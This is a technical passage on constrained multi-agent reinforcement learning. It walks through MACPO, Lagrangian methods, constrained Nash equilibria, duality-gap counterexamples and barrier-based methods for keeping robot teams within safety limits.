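The trust region is necessary because the predictions come from runs of the current policy. They add up the effect of changing each step's action separately, so they leave out the combined effect of several changes. Suppose a drone turns sharply at each of two steps, independently, with probability p, and loses control if it turns sharply at both. Its risk of losing control is p². If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the predicted risk is 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the true risk is 0.04. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the predicted risk is 0.11 and the true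 risk is 0.36. The error is the square of the change in p, so small updates keep it small.

### When every agent updates

Changes by different agents combine in the same way, as in the 0/1 example, where both agents judged action 1 by their partner's old behaviour.

MACPO, one of two algorithms that *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* introduced, therefore updates the agents one after another. Each agent judges the reward of its new policy against the new policies of the agents that have already moved. For cost, it uses a bound on what agent i will pay after all the updates:

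Cᵢ + Lᵢ + ν(D₁ + … + Dₙ) ≤ dᵢ.

Here Cᵢ is the agent's current cost, Lᵢ is the predicted effect of its own new policy, and Dⱼ is the KL divergence between agent j's old and new policies. ν is the coefficient from the earlier discussion of changing policies.

Suppose two agents each have a cost of 9 and a limit of 10, with ν = 100. Agent 1 goes first and chooses a policy with L₁ = 0.5 and D₁ = 0.003, which brings its bound to 9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 9.8. Agent 2 may then change by at most D₂ = 0.002, because a larger change would push agent 1's bound above 10. Agent 1's change also uses up 0.3 of agent 2's slack. If agent 2 changes by the full 0.002, that uses another 0.2, so its new policy may add at most 0.5 to its predicted cost. Agent 1 could have changed by up to 0.01 without pushing agent 2's bound above 10, so going first is an advantage. The algorithm draws a new random order for every iteration.

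According to the paper's theorem, the team's reward never falls and every agent stays within its limits at every iteration. The proof requires the first joint policy to be safe, but the pseudocode allows an unsafe one.

The proof also appears to have a gap, because the bound includes the direct effect of an agent's own change but not that of its partners' changes. Suppose agent 1 works under a gate that agent 2 controls. If the gate closes, it hits agent 1, which incurs a cost of 1. Nothing agent 1 does affects its cost, so L₁ is zero. The coefficient ν for its cost is also zero, because it depends on the largest difference agent 1's own actions can make. The bound therefore implies that agent 1's cost cannot rise, but that cost doubles if agent 2 closes the gate in 10% of runs instead of 5%.

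This counterexample is an illustration, not a published critique. A natural repair would be to predict cost using the partners' new policies, as the algorithm already does for reward. Until someone fixes the proof, the claim that the algorithm is safe at every iteration remains unproven.

### From the theorem to neural networks

The algorithm in the theorem requires knowledge of the effect of every action in every state, which is impossible to get in a large task. The practical version of MACPO uses neural networks to estimate these effects from samples. It limits the average policy change over the states the agents visit instead of the largest change in any state, and it treats cost as a linear function of the network's parameters.

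It also leaves out the deductions for other agents' changes. Each agent compares its own predicted cost with its full limit, so two agents can use the same slack, as they did in the 0/1 example. A small trust region reduces the resulting error but doesn't remove it. If an update breaks the limit, MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers the predicted cost and ignores reward.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, the paper's other algorithm, also updates the agents in sequence but uses Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the penalty for cost. It is simpler to program because it replaces the trust region with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. At each iteration, every agent starts with a penalty weight of zero, then adjusts its policy and the weight together over a few steps. The paper used five steps, which by its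 own account may be too few early in training.

The original experiments, from 2021, divided the joints of simulated robots among several agents. In one task, an ant-like robot ran along a corridor 9 metres wide and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. In another, robot arms fitted a peg into a hole. With five random seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought the cost down to zero or nearly zero, while three algorithms without cost limits kept violating the constraints. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally got more reward than MACPO, but neither got more than HAPPO, one of the unconstrained algorithms, on any task.

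The policies were unsafe at the start, so these runs did not meet the theorem's starting condition. They are evidence that the algorithms can bring a team back within its limits, but not that they keep it safe throughout training. The costs came from obstacles and falls, not from agents colliding with one another.

### Accidents that an average allows

Policies that always meet an average limit can still cause thousands of collisions over a long training run, as an earlier example showed. Rare accidents are also hard to measure. Suppose a team may have at most 0.01 collisions per run on average, and its true average is 0.008. About 45% of 100-run batches then contain no collision. After such a batch, the algorithm estimates a collision rate of zero, and a Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on collisions. If the true average were 0.02, twice the limit, about 13% of batches would still contain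 no collision. When each agent has its own penalty, several agents may take more risks after the same collision-free batch. In the 0/1 example, if both agents choose action 1 twice as often, the accident rate quadruples.

A limit on average cost also may not distinguish frequent minor accidents from rare severe ones. Suppose a scrape has a cost of 1 and a crash has a cost of 50. A policy with eight scrapes per run has the same average cost as one with three scrapes per run and a crash in every tenth run. A designer could distinguish these policies by assigning a higher cost to crashes, but the estimated average would then depend even more on a few rare runs.

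### One limit per agent, or one for the team

Suppose ten robots share a warehouse, and each is limited to an average cost of 1 per run. The robot at the busiest crossing averages 3 and the other nine average 0.5 each, for a total of 7.5. A team limit of 10 would allow this, but the busy robot exceeds its individual limit. A team limit lets the agents take more risk where the work requires it, while individual limits prevent the risk from concentrating on one robot and whoever works near it.

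The number of collisions a limit allows also depends on how the designer counts costs. Suppose ten robots each have a limit of 1, and both robots in a collision record a cost of 1. When all ten have reached their limits, they have had five collisions. A team limit of 10 would allow ten collisions if each were counted once. If individual limits stay at 1 as the team grows, the total cost allowed also grows, so twenty robots are allowed twice as much as ten.

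Aydeniz and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in their method, E2C. With individual limits, each agent has its own penalty weight and estimates its cost from local information. With a team limit, the agents share one penalty weight and one cost estimate, computed from every agent's observations and actions. The shared estimate can capture interactions between agents, but its input grows with the number of agents.

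E2C also encourages exploration, because limits may lead agents to stop exploring before they find a good way to cooperate. Some constrained methods do this by rewarding random action choices, which can itself cause violations. E2C instead rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations. In simpler tasks, the bonus is 1/n for an observation the agent has made n times. In more complex ones, it is log(1 + D), where D is the distance to the kth most similar observation so far. A collision may also produce an unfamiliar observation, so the penalty on cost must then outweigh the bonus.

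The reduction of up to 50% in unsafe behaviour comes from simulations with six, eight or ten rovers. Three or four rovers had to observe a target at the same time to earn a reward, and collisions counted as a cost. Over ten runs per method, E2C had about half the cost of MAPPO without limits and earned a comparable reward. Because E2C adds both a cost limit and an exploration bonus, the comparison measures their combined effect.

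In another test, with six rovers, two needed per target and a cost limit of 2, E2C had slightly more cost than a constrained version of MAPPO without the bonus, but earned much more reward. The bonus therefore improved the task result but not safety in that test. In some of the other simulations, constrained agents without the bonus stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task.

The team limit did better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew, but the two gave similar results in two tasks with an opponent that was also learning. In the main rover tests, the team limits ranged from 20 to 75 in episodes of at most 80 steps, so a team could meet its limit and still collide many times. The published curves also average over the last hundred episodes, which can hide short bursts of collisions.

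### Using information from neighbours

A cost estimate that covers the whole team becomes unwieldy as the team grows. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) uses a network that passes messages between nearby agents. Each agent receives information from its immediate neighbours in the first round of messages and from their neighbours in the second. The network combines the messages into a summary of fixed length, so designers can train it on a small team and use it on a larger one without retraining. Du and colleagues report that their method scaled better than recent methods in simulation, and they also ran it on wheeled vehicles.

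A policy that meets its limits in a small team may break them in a larger one, even if it can run there, so it needs testing again at the larger size. Three vehicles form 3 pairs that could collide, and thirty form 435.

The method also extends MACPO's recovery step to several limits. It gives each broken limit a weight that grows exponentially with the excess. If one cost is 2 over its limit and another is 1 over, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. A cost within its limit has a weight of zero, however close it is to the limit, so a recovery step may fix one violation and cause another.

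*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes each agent's policy depend directly on its neighbours' states and policy parameters, so its behaviour adjusts as they learn. In the experiment, an agent's own parameters had a weight of 0.9 and the average of its neighbours' had 0.1. Agents share their true parameters and Lagrange multipliers only with direct neighbours and estimate everyone else's.

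In the experiment, 25 agents on a 5 × 5 grid transmitted through 16 shared access points. A transmission failed if another agent used the same access point at the same time. Each agent had a budget equivalent to transmitting in about 36% of time slots, and all the methods started over budget. Across 16 random seeds, the new method came within budget first, stayed furthest below the limit and earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier distributed method.

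Dai and colleagues prove that the policy updates approach a point where small changes no longer help, to within an error that depends on how far each agent can see. They acknowledge that a policy at such a point may still break its limits. The experiment is also a weak test of local information, because agents used rewards from up to three links away, a range that covers at least 16 of the 25 agents on this grid.

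### Forecasting hazards

A penalty on cost reacts to violations after they happen. In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) try to warn agents beforehand. Each agent predicts the probability that it will incur a high cost within a set number of steps. If the probability passes a threshold, the agent posts a short message in a shared memory with a summary of its state, its intended movement and whether it will yield. Other agents read a few of these messages before they act. The method also penalizes the team's average cost.

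At the junction, such messages could help two cars decide which should wait. But the agents have to learn what the yield signal means, and the method doesn't ensure that exactly one yields. The predictor also learns from past violations, so it is least reliable early in training.

An optional control keeps the number of warnings near a target by moving the threshold that triggers them. Suppose the target is 10% of steps, and a crowded period triggers warnings on 40%. The control then raises the threshold until agents send warnings on only about 10% of steps, even though the danger has grown.

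The table compares cost during training with final cost. Its values are averages over a set of simulated movement tasks, with three random seeds per method. Early return covers the first million steps, and the last column gives the best return at any checkpoint that met the cost limit.

| Method | Peak cost | Final cost | Early return | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 525.34 | 1,023 | 866 |
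| HAPPO | 792 | 536.05 | 1,124 | 1,023 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.94 | 622 | 738 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.54 | 881 | 1,593 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.30 | 1,221 | 1,709 |

Co2PO's best return within the limit was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its peak cost was roughly a hundred times as high and its final cost eight times as high. Patel and Truong describe the early violations as intentional, because they let the agents explore. Accepting those violations for a higher return may be reasonable in a simulator, where they damage nothing, but on real robots they could cause very expensive damage.

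The peak figures may also understate what happened in training. They come from separate evaluations at checkpoints, in which the agents did not choose actions at random, so they leave out accidents caused by exploration and any peaks between checkpoints.

The results are unclear for a second group of tasks, in which agents navigate to goals in a shared space. Patel and Truong write that no method met the cost limit on these tasks, but they also list returns within the limit for every method, including 13 for HAPPO and 10 for Co2PO.

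### Where a soft limit is enough

Occasional violations are acceptable when the agents can make up for them later. If a fleet of robots has an energy budget of 100 kWh a day, using 120 on Monday and 80 on Tuesday costs the same as using 100 on both days. A transmitter that exceeds its budget early can send less later, and a traffic controller can offset a long queue in the morning with shorter ones in the afternoon. In these cases, a strict limit at every step would restrict the agents without preventing much harm.

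The same quantity can need both a limit on its average and a limit at every step. In the earlier example, two machines each draw 1 kilowatt from a circuit that can supply only 1. If each runs half the time, independently of the other, their average load is 1 kilowatt, which meets an average limit of 1. But both run at once 25% of the time, which overloads the circuit. A price on average use can control the electricity bill, but preventing the overload takes a rule that applies at every step, such as a shield that never lets both machines run together.

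## Can agents that learn separately satisfy a shared constraint?

The Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward, and looks for a weight at which agents that maximize the result also stay within the safety limit. For a single agent, there is always a weight at which the best policy within the limit is one of the policies that maximize this penalized reward. When several agents choose their actions separately, there may be no such weight, even if they all have the same reward.

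### Equilibria within a limit

When agents have different goals, usually no joint policy is best for all of them, so researchers look for an equilibrium instead. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, look for a constrained Nash equilibrium, which applies the generalised Nash equilibrium from earlier to a limit on average cost. The joint policy meets the limit, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy in a way that still meets the limit. In an ε-equilibrium, an agent can gain at most ε from such a change.

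Agents with conflicting goals can chase one another in circles and never reach an equilibrium. The paper therefore concentrates on potential games, in which a single function Φ of the joint policy reflects every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its own expected reward and Φ change by the same amount:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

If all agents receive the same reward, Φ is the expected reward. But agents in a potential game can also compete. Suppose two drivers each choose between a short road and a long road. The short road gives a driver a reward of 10 if it is alone there and 6 if both drivers take it. The long road gives 8 alone and 4 shared. Each driver would like the short road to itself. Let Φ be 16 when both take the short road, 18 when they split up and 12 when both take the long road. If one driver leaves a shared short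 road, its reward rises from 6 to 8 and Φ rises from 16 to 18. Whenever one driver switches roads, Φ changes by the same amount as that driver's reward.

Any joint policy that maximises Φ within the limit is a constrained Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain by changing its policy without breaking the limit, that change would also raise Φ, so Φ would not be at its maximum. But agents can also settle at an equilibrium where Φ is well below its maximum, and they usually can't maximise Φ directly because they don't know it.

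### A game in which no price works

Alatur and colleagues use a game with one state and two agents to prove that penalties can fail. Both agents receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both play 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2. If the agents independently play 2 with probabilities p and q, they get

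reward = 3 − p − q + 3pq, cost = pq.

For any given cost, the reward is highest when p = q. At the limit of 1/2, the best choice is p = q ≈ 0.71, which earns a reward of about 3.09. When the cost is 4/9 or less, the agents earn at most 3, which they could also get by always playing 1.

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the team maximises 3 − p − q + (3 − λ)pq. This is linear in each of p and q, so a pure joint action always achieves the best score. Both playing 1 scores 3, and both playing 2 scores 4 − λ. If λ is below 1, both play 2 and the cost is twice the limit, while if λ is above 1, both play 1 and use none of the allowed cost. At exactly 1 the two options tie, so the agents have no reason to prefer the safe one. No value of λ leads them to the mixture that earns 3.09.

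The dual problem measures this failure. It adds λ times the allowance to the team's score, so the best score is the larger of 3 + λ/2 and 4 − λ/2. Its minimum, 3.5 at λ = 1, is an upper bound on the reward the agents can get within the limit. A single agent can always reach its bound, a property called strong duality, but these two agents fall about 0.41 short.

They could close the gap with a shared coin toss. If both play 1 on heads and both play 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. The agents therefore lose 0.41 because their random choices are uncorrelated.

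| How the agents choose | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Both always play 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Each independently plays 2 with probability 0.71 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| One shared coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate coin for each agent | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The agents can share a coin without communicating during the run if an engineer gives them the same list of random numbers beforehand. But if one agent falls a step behind in the list, their choices become independent, as in the last row. That lowers their reward here, and in the 0/1 example it would cause accidents.

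Agents that learn by small separate changes can do worse than the dual problem would lead us to expect. Suppose both agents start by playing action 2, and the price λ starts at zero and rises by 0.25 after each batch of runs that is over the limit. An agent scores 2 if it switches to action 1 alone and 4 − λ if it stays with action 2, so neither switches until the price passes 2. The team therefore stays at twice the limit for nine batches. Then both agents switch to action 1 and the price falls back to zero, but they never return to action 2, because switching back alone would lower the reward from 3 to 2.

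Closing the duality gap does not solve the problem either. Alatur and colleagues raise both rewards of 2 to 3, which makes the expected reward 3 + pq and the best safe reward 3.5, the same as the dual value. But with a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the score is 3 + pq − pq = 3 for every joint policy, including the unsafe one that always incurs a cost of 1.

These games show that a Lagrangian penalty can fail, but not that it usually does. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which Lagrangian methods did well on cooperative tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs under control in the simulations described earlier. Alatur and colleagues leave open which conditions make the penalty reliable.

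### Learning in turns

The alternative that Alatur and colleagues propose, CA-CMPG, searches for an equilibrium directly. It starts from a joint policy that meets the limit and repeats three steps:

1. Each agent works out its best policy while the others keep theirs fixed, considering only policies that keep the team within the limit.
2. The agent that would gain the most adopts its new policy. The others keep their old ones.
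3. If no agent would gain more than ε/2, the algorithm stops.

While the others hold still, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem without non-stationarity, and existing price-based methods work again.

Letting only one agent switch keeps the cost within the limit. Suppose the two agents in the counterexample each start by playing 2 half the time, for a cost of 1/4. Each one's best response is to play 2 every time, which raises the cost to the limit of 1/2 if the other doesn't change. If both switched, the cost would be 1. Under CA-CMPG only one switches. This brings the cost to the limit, so the other agent can't play 2 any more often, and they end at a reward of 3, below the 3.09 they could earn by playing 2 with equal probabilities.

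CA-CMPG stops because each switch raises Φ by more than ε/2, and Φ can rise by at most nH in total with n agents, H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm therefore needs at most 2nH/ε rounds, or 240 for two agents with six steps and ε = 0.1. The proof also requires every agent to stay within the limit. If even slight violations are allowed, the agents can get stuck at a joint policy that breaks the limit and isn't an equilibrium.

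So far the agents know how the environment works. Alatur and colleagues also cover agents that know the rewards and costs but have to learn by acting how the state changes, and that must explore safely while they do so. That guarantee requires

- a joint policy that meets the limit at the start,
- a single constraint, because of the single-agent algorithm they build on, and
- a margin c > 0 such that, whenever the others follow policies that can be part of a safe joint policy, each agent can find a policy of its own that brings the expected cost to c or more below the limit.

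With probability at least 1 − δ, the agents then reach an ε-equilibrium after a number of samples on the order of

n S² H¹⁰ (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / (ε⁵c²),

where S is the number of states and Aᵢ is the number of actions agent i has. This leaves out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 32. If the agents can instead query a simulator at any state and action, halving ε multiplies the bound by only 8.

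Requiring a margin rules out some simple tasks. Suppose the tray carried by the two robots may tip on at most 10% of steps. If one robot lifts on 10% of steps, the best the other can do is keep still, and the tray tips on exactly 10% of steps. The second robot can't create any margin alone, so c would have to be zero and the theorem does not apply.

The bound is also far too large to use as a practical sample count. In one of the paper's experiments, two agents cross a 4 × 4 grid in six steps, with four actions each. The game has 256 states, one for each pair of positions. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁰ samples. Learning might need far fewer in practice, but Alatur and colleagues ran both experiments with the environment's rules known in advance, so they did not test safe exploration.

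On the grid, the designer allowed the agents an average of at most 0.1 collisions per run. As the agents learned, their average rose from zero to near the limit without exceeding it, because they earned more reward by allowing some collisions. One solution of the dual problem, however, had them collide in every run.

### Learning at the same time

If ten agents take turns learning, nine must keep their policies fixed while one learns, and all ten must agree on whose turn it is. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) avoids turn-taking with iProxCMPG, an algorithm in which all agents update at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the cost, but not what the other agents do.

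In terms of reward, each update aims for the joint policy π that maximises

Φ(π) − ‖π − πᵗ‖²/(2η), subject to C(π) + ‖π − πᵗ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ d,

where πᵗ is the current joint policy, C is the expected cost, d is the limit and β is a safety margin. The squared distance appears twice. It discourages large moves, and it also charges them against the limit. Suppose d = 10, β = 0.2 and η = 0.5. A new policy with a cost of 9.5 then leaves 0.3 for movement, so it may lie at most about 0.55 away from the current one. If η is small enough, the squared terms also turn a problem with many local optima into one with a single solution.

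The agents can increase Φ together without access to Φ or the joint policy. When one agent changes its policy slightly, Φ changes exactly as much as that agent's own reward does, so each agent only has to follow the slope of its own reward. At each small step of an inner loop, an agent checks the estimated cost, then updates its policy to raise its reward if the cost is acceptable and to lower the cost otherwise.

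The agents must all make the same choice between reducing cost and pursuing reward, which is why Jordan and colleagues assume a common cost. If one robot recorded a collision and another did not, the first would try to reduce the cost while the second kept pursuing reward. Jordan and colleagues leave costs that differ between agents to future work. Agents with the same cost but different limits can all adopt the strictest limit, provided they are willing to share it.

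The agents are not fully independent under this method. At the end of each inner loop, they pick one of the recent joint policies at random. They must all pick the same one, so they need a shared random number, much like the coin above. They must also run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues describe as possible implicit coordination, and start from a joint policy that is strictly within the limit.

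Jordan and colleagues do not guarantee safety at every step. If the agents solved each update exactly, every resulting policy would meet the limit by a margin of β. The actual algorithm only approximates the solution, and the proof bounds the expected cost averaged over the policies it picks from at random. With a limit of 10, the algorithm could be equally likely to pick a policy that costs 8 or one that costs 11, since their average is 9.5. The agents also run these policies during training to collect data, and they start reducing the cost only after an estimate is too high.

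The number of samples grows as ε⁻⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. The theorem guarantees that one of the policies the algorithm produces is, in expectation, an ε-equilibrium, but the algorithm returns the last one. Jordan and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated factories that choose between clean and dirty production and on an energy market. The constraints were a minimum level of production and a cap on the energy supplied, where small violations do little harm. In both tests, the agents met the constraint approximately or on average.

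### A manager who adjusts the price

Someone outside the game can also set the price. *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2024) studies a manager who doesn't know the agents' objectives and sees only how far their combined behaviour is from a target. Suppose an electricity company wants two households to use 12 units in total, and each household uses 10 − λ units at a price of λ. The right price is 4, but the company doesn't know the formula. At a price of zero, the load is 20, which is 8 too high, so the company raises the price by a fraction of 8 and measures the load again. Meanwhile, the households keep adjusting their use to suit themselves.

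This works because the game is assumed to be strongly monotone, as the paper's title states. Each price then has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in price moves that equilibrium only a little. The same kind of price failed in the counterexample, where both agents playing 1 and both playing 2 are equilibria at a price of 1, and the team's best choice jumps from a cost of 1 to a cost of 0 as the price passes 1.

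Chandak and colleagues prove that the agents meet the target in the limit with probability 1. The mean squared error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), so the typical error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/8). If the bound is tight, halving the typical error takes 256 times as many steps. While the agents are still converging, the load may exceed the target, so the method can't rule out an overload.

A single price also affects how agents share a limit. In the earlier example of two robots with 1 metre of slack, one robot taking the whole metre was an equilibrium. Suppose a robot that advances m metres earns m − m²/2. Another centimetre is then worth nothing to the robot that took the metre but is still valuable to the other. If both face the same price per metre, they value extra distance equally and advance half a metre each. An equilibrium with a shared price like this is called a variational equilibrium.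 *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, every variational equilibrium is also a generalised one, and studies how quickly agents learn it when the shared constraints are linear.

### Opponents with a shared budget

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let two such players learn an unknown game while their combined expected cost must stay within a budget b. Each player has its own state, which the other can't affect, and the constraint is

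(player 1's cost) + (player 2's cost) ≤ b.

A sum of separate costs like this can describe a shared supply of energy or money, but not a collision.

The players explore optimistically and pay a price that reflects the violations so far. After T episodes, the total violation is on the order of

(X + Y) L √(T(A + B)),

where X and Y are the players' numbers of states, A and B their numbers of actions, and L the length of an episode. The gap between the players' results and those of an equilibrium has a bound of the same size. Researchers call such a bound sublinear because it grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per episode tends to zero.

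A sublinear bound on the total excess still allows violations to continue. If the bound is √T, it allows a total excess of 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total harm keeps growing. The bound can also be very loose early on. With 100 states, 5 actions per player and 10 steps per episode, it equals about 6,300√T. The excess in one episode cannot exceed 20, so the total cannot exceed 20T, and the bound only improves on that limit after about 100,000 episodes.

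The total violation also lets episodes under budget offset episodes over it, because Ding and colleagues sum cost minus budget over all episodes and count the result only if it is positive. With a budget of 10, costs that alternate between 15 and 5 give a total violation of zero, although every second episode is 5 over budget. A stricter measure would sum only the excesses, and for these costs it would grow by 5 every two episodes.

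*Decentralized Nash Equilibria Learning for Online Game with Bandit Feedback* (Meng, Li and Chen, 2022) uses the same measure for players whose rewards and constraints change over time. Each player sees only its own results after acting and exchanges information with its neighbours. The total violation grows sublinearly if the equilibrium moves slowly enough. The players learn by adding small random changes to their actions. The method keeps each player's changed action within its private limits, but does not ensure that the combined actions satisfy the shared constraint.

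Ding and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no player can keep both its regret and its total constraint violation sublinear, even against an opponent with a fixed policy. They therefore assume that each action's average costs stay the same.

### Staying within the limit at every step

Some newer methods do keep the agents within a shared constraint throughout. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) uses a log barrier, which adds

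η log(slack)

to the objective. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, and its slope is η/slack, so the push away from the limit is 100 times as strong at a slack of 0.01 as at a slack of 1. The method also shortens its steps near the limit so that it does not jump across. Every intermediate joint action therefore satisfies the constraint. The paper points out that iProxCMPG lacks this property.

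The small steps slow learning, with the number of steps growing as ε⁻³, compared with ε⁻² in an earlier result for similar games without shared constraints. The ε⁻³ result covers potential games with continuous actions, not Markov games in which the state changes. It could probably apply to the counterexample if each agent's probability of playing 2 counts as its action, since the cost pq is linear in p for any fixed q. The agents would then stay within the limit, but they could still settle at an equilibrium that earns 3.

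Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, add a control barrier function to the rule players use to adjust their decisions. They prove that players who start within the shared constraint never leave it, and that the game's exact generalised Nash equilibrium is the stable resting point of the process. In one version players need to know everyone's decisions, and in another only those of their neighbours. They tested the method in numerical simulations.

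*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) presents a method for teams that repeat the same task. The method stores the joint trajectories that the team has already completed safely. On the next attempt, the players may try something new only if their plan leads to a stored joint state, because they know a safe way to finish from there. They also accept a new joint trajectory only if it leaves no player worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, these rules guarantee that a feasible plan always remains and that no player's result gets worse from one attempt to the next. The paper's example has three players planning their movements. The guarantee depends on a good model, and the paper leaves robustness to model errors to future work.

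All three methods protect the agents during learning by restricting how they move from one joint choice to the next. To do this, they need more information than iProxCMPG does, such as the remaining slack or a set of safe trajectories.

### Partners that ignore the limit

In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no agent can earn more by changing only its own strategy while respecting the limit. Using this definition assumes that every agent wants to respect the limit or has to. In the counterexample, both agents play 2 with probability 0.71 and earn 3.09. If agent 1 ignored the limit and always played 2, it would earn about 3.41, and the expected cost would rise to 0.71. The original outcome is still a constrained Nash equilibrium because this change breaks the limit.

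Agent 2 can protect the team by itself if it plays 2 at most half the time, since the cost then can't exceed 1/2 whatever agent 1 does. The two still earn 3 if agent 1 always plays 2. Neither robot can protect the tray by itself, because if the other lifts at random half the time, the tray tips on half the steps whatever the first robot does.

Alatur and colleagues define the Slater constant, which measures this difference. Each agent's margin is how far below the limit it can bring the cost when the other agents follow the policies that make this hardest. The constant is the smallest margin across all agents. In the counterexample it is 1/2, because an agent that always plays 1 brings the cost to zero. For the tray, with its limit of 10%, it is −0.4. They use the constant to bound the number of samples, but a positive value also means that each agent could enforce the limit alone.

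A shared constraint can reward the agent that ignores it. If one driver always enters a junction without waiting, a careful driver avoids a collision by letting the careless one go first every time. In a zero-sum game with a shared budget of 10 units, a player that uses 9 leaves its opponent only 1, so using up the budget becomes a way to win.

A price removes this advantage only if the agent pays it. Chandak and colleagues assume that players respond to the current price and don't plan ahead to manipulate it. They argue that one player in a large network has too little influence to gain from manipulation, and they conjecture that even a large group could not gain over time. A shield on the careless driver's car would work whatever the driver wants, but someone must have the authority to install it.
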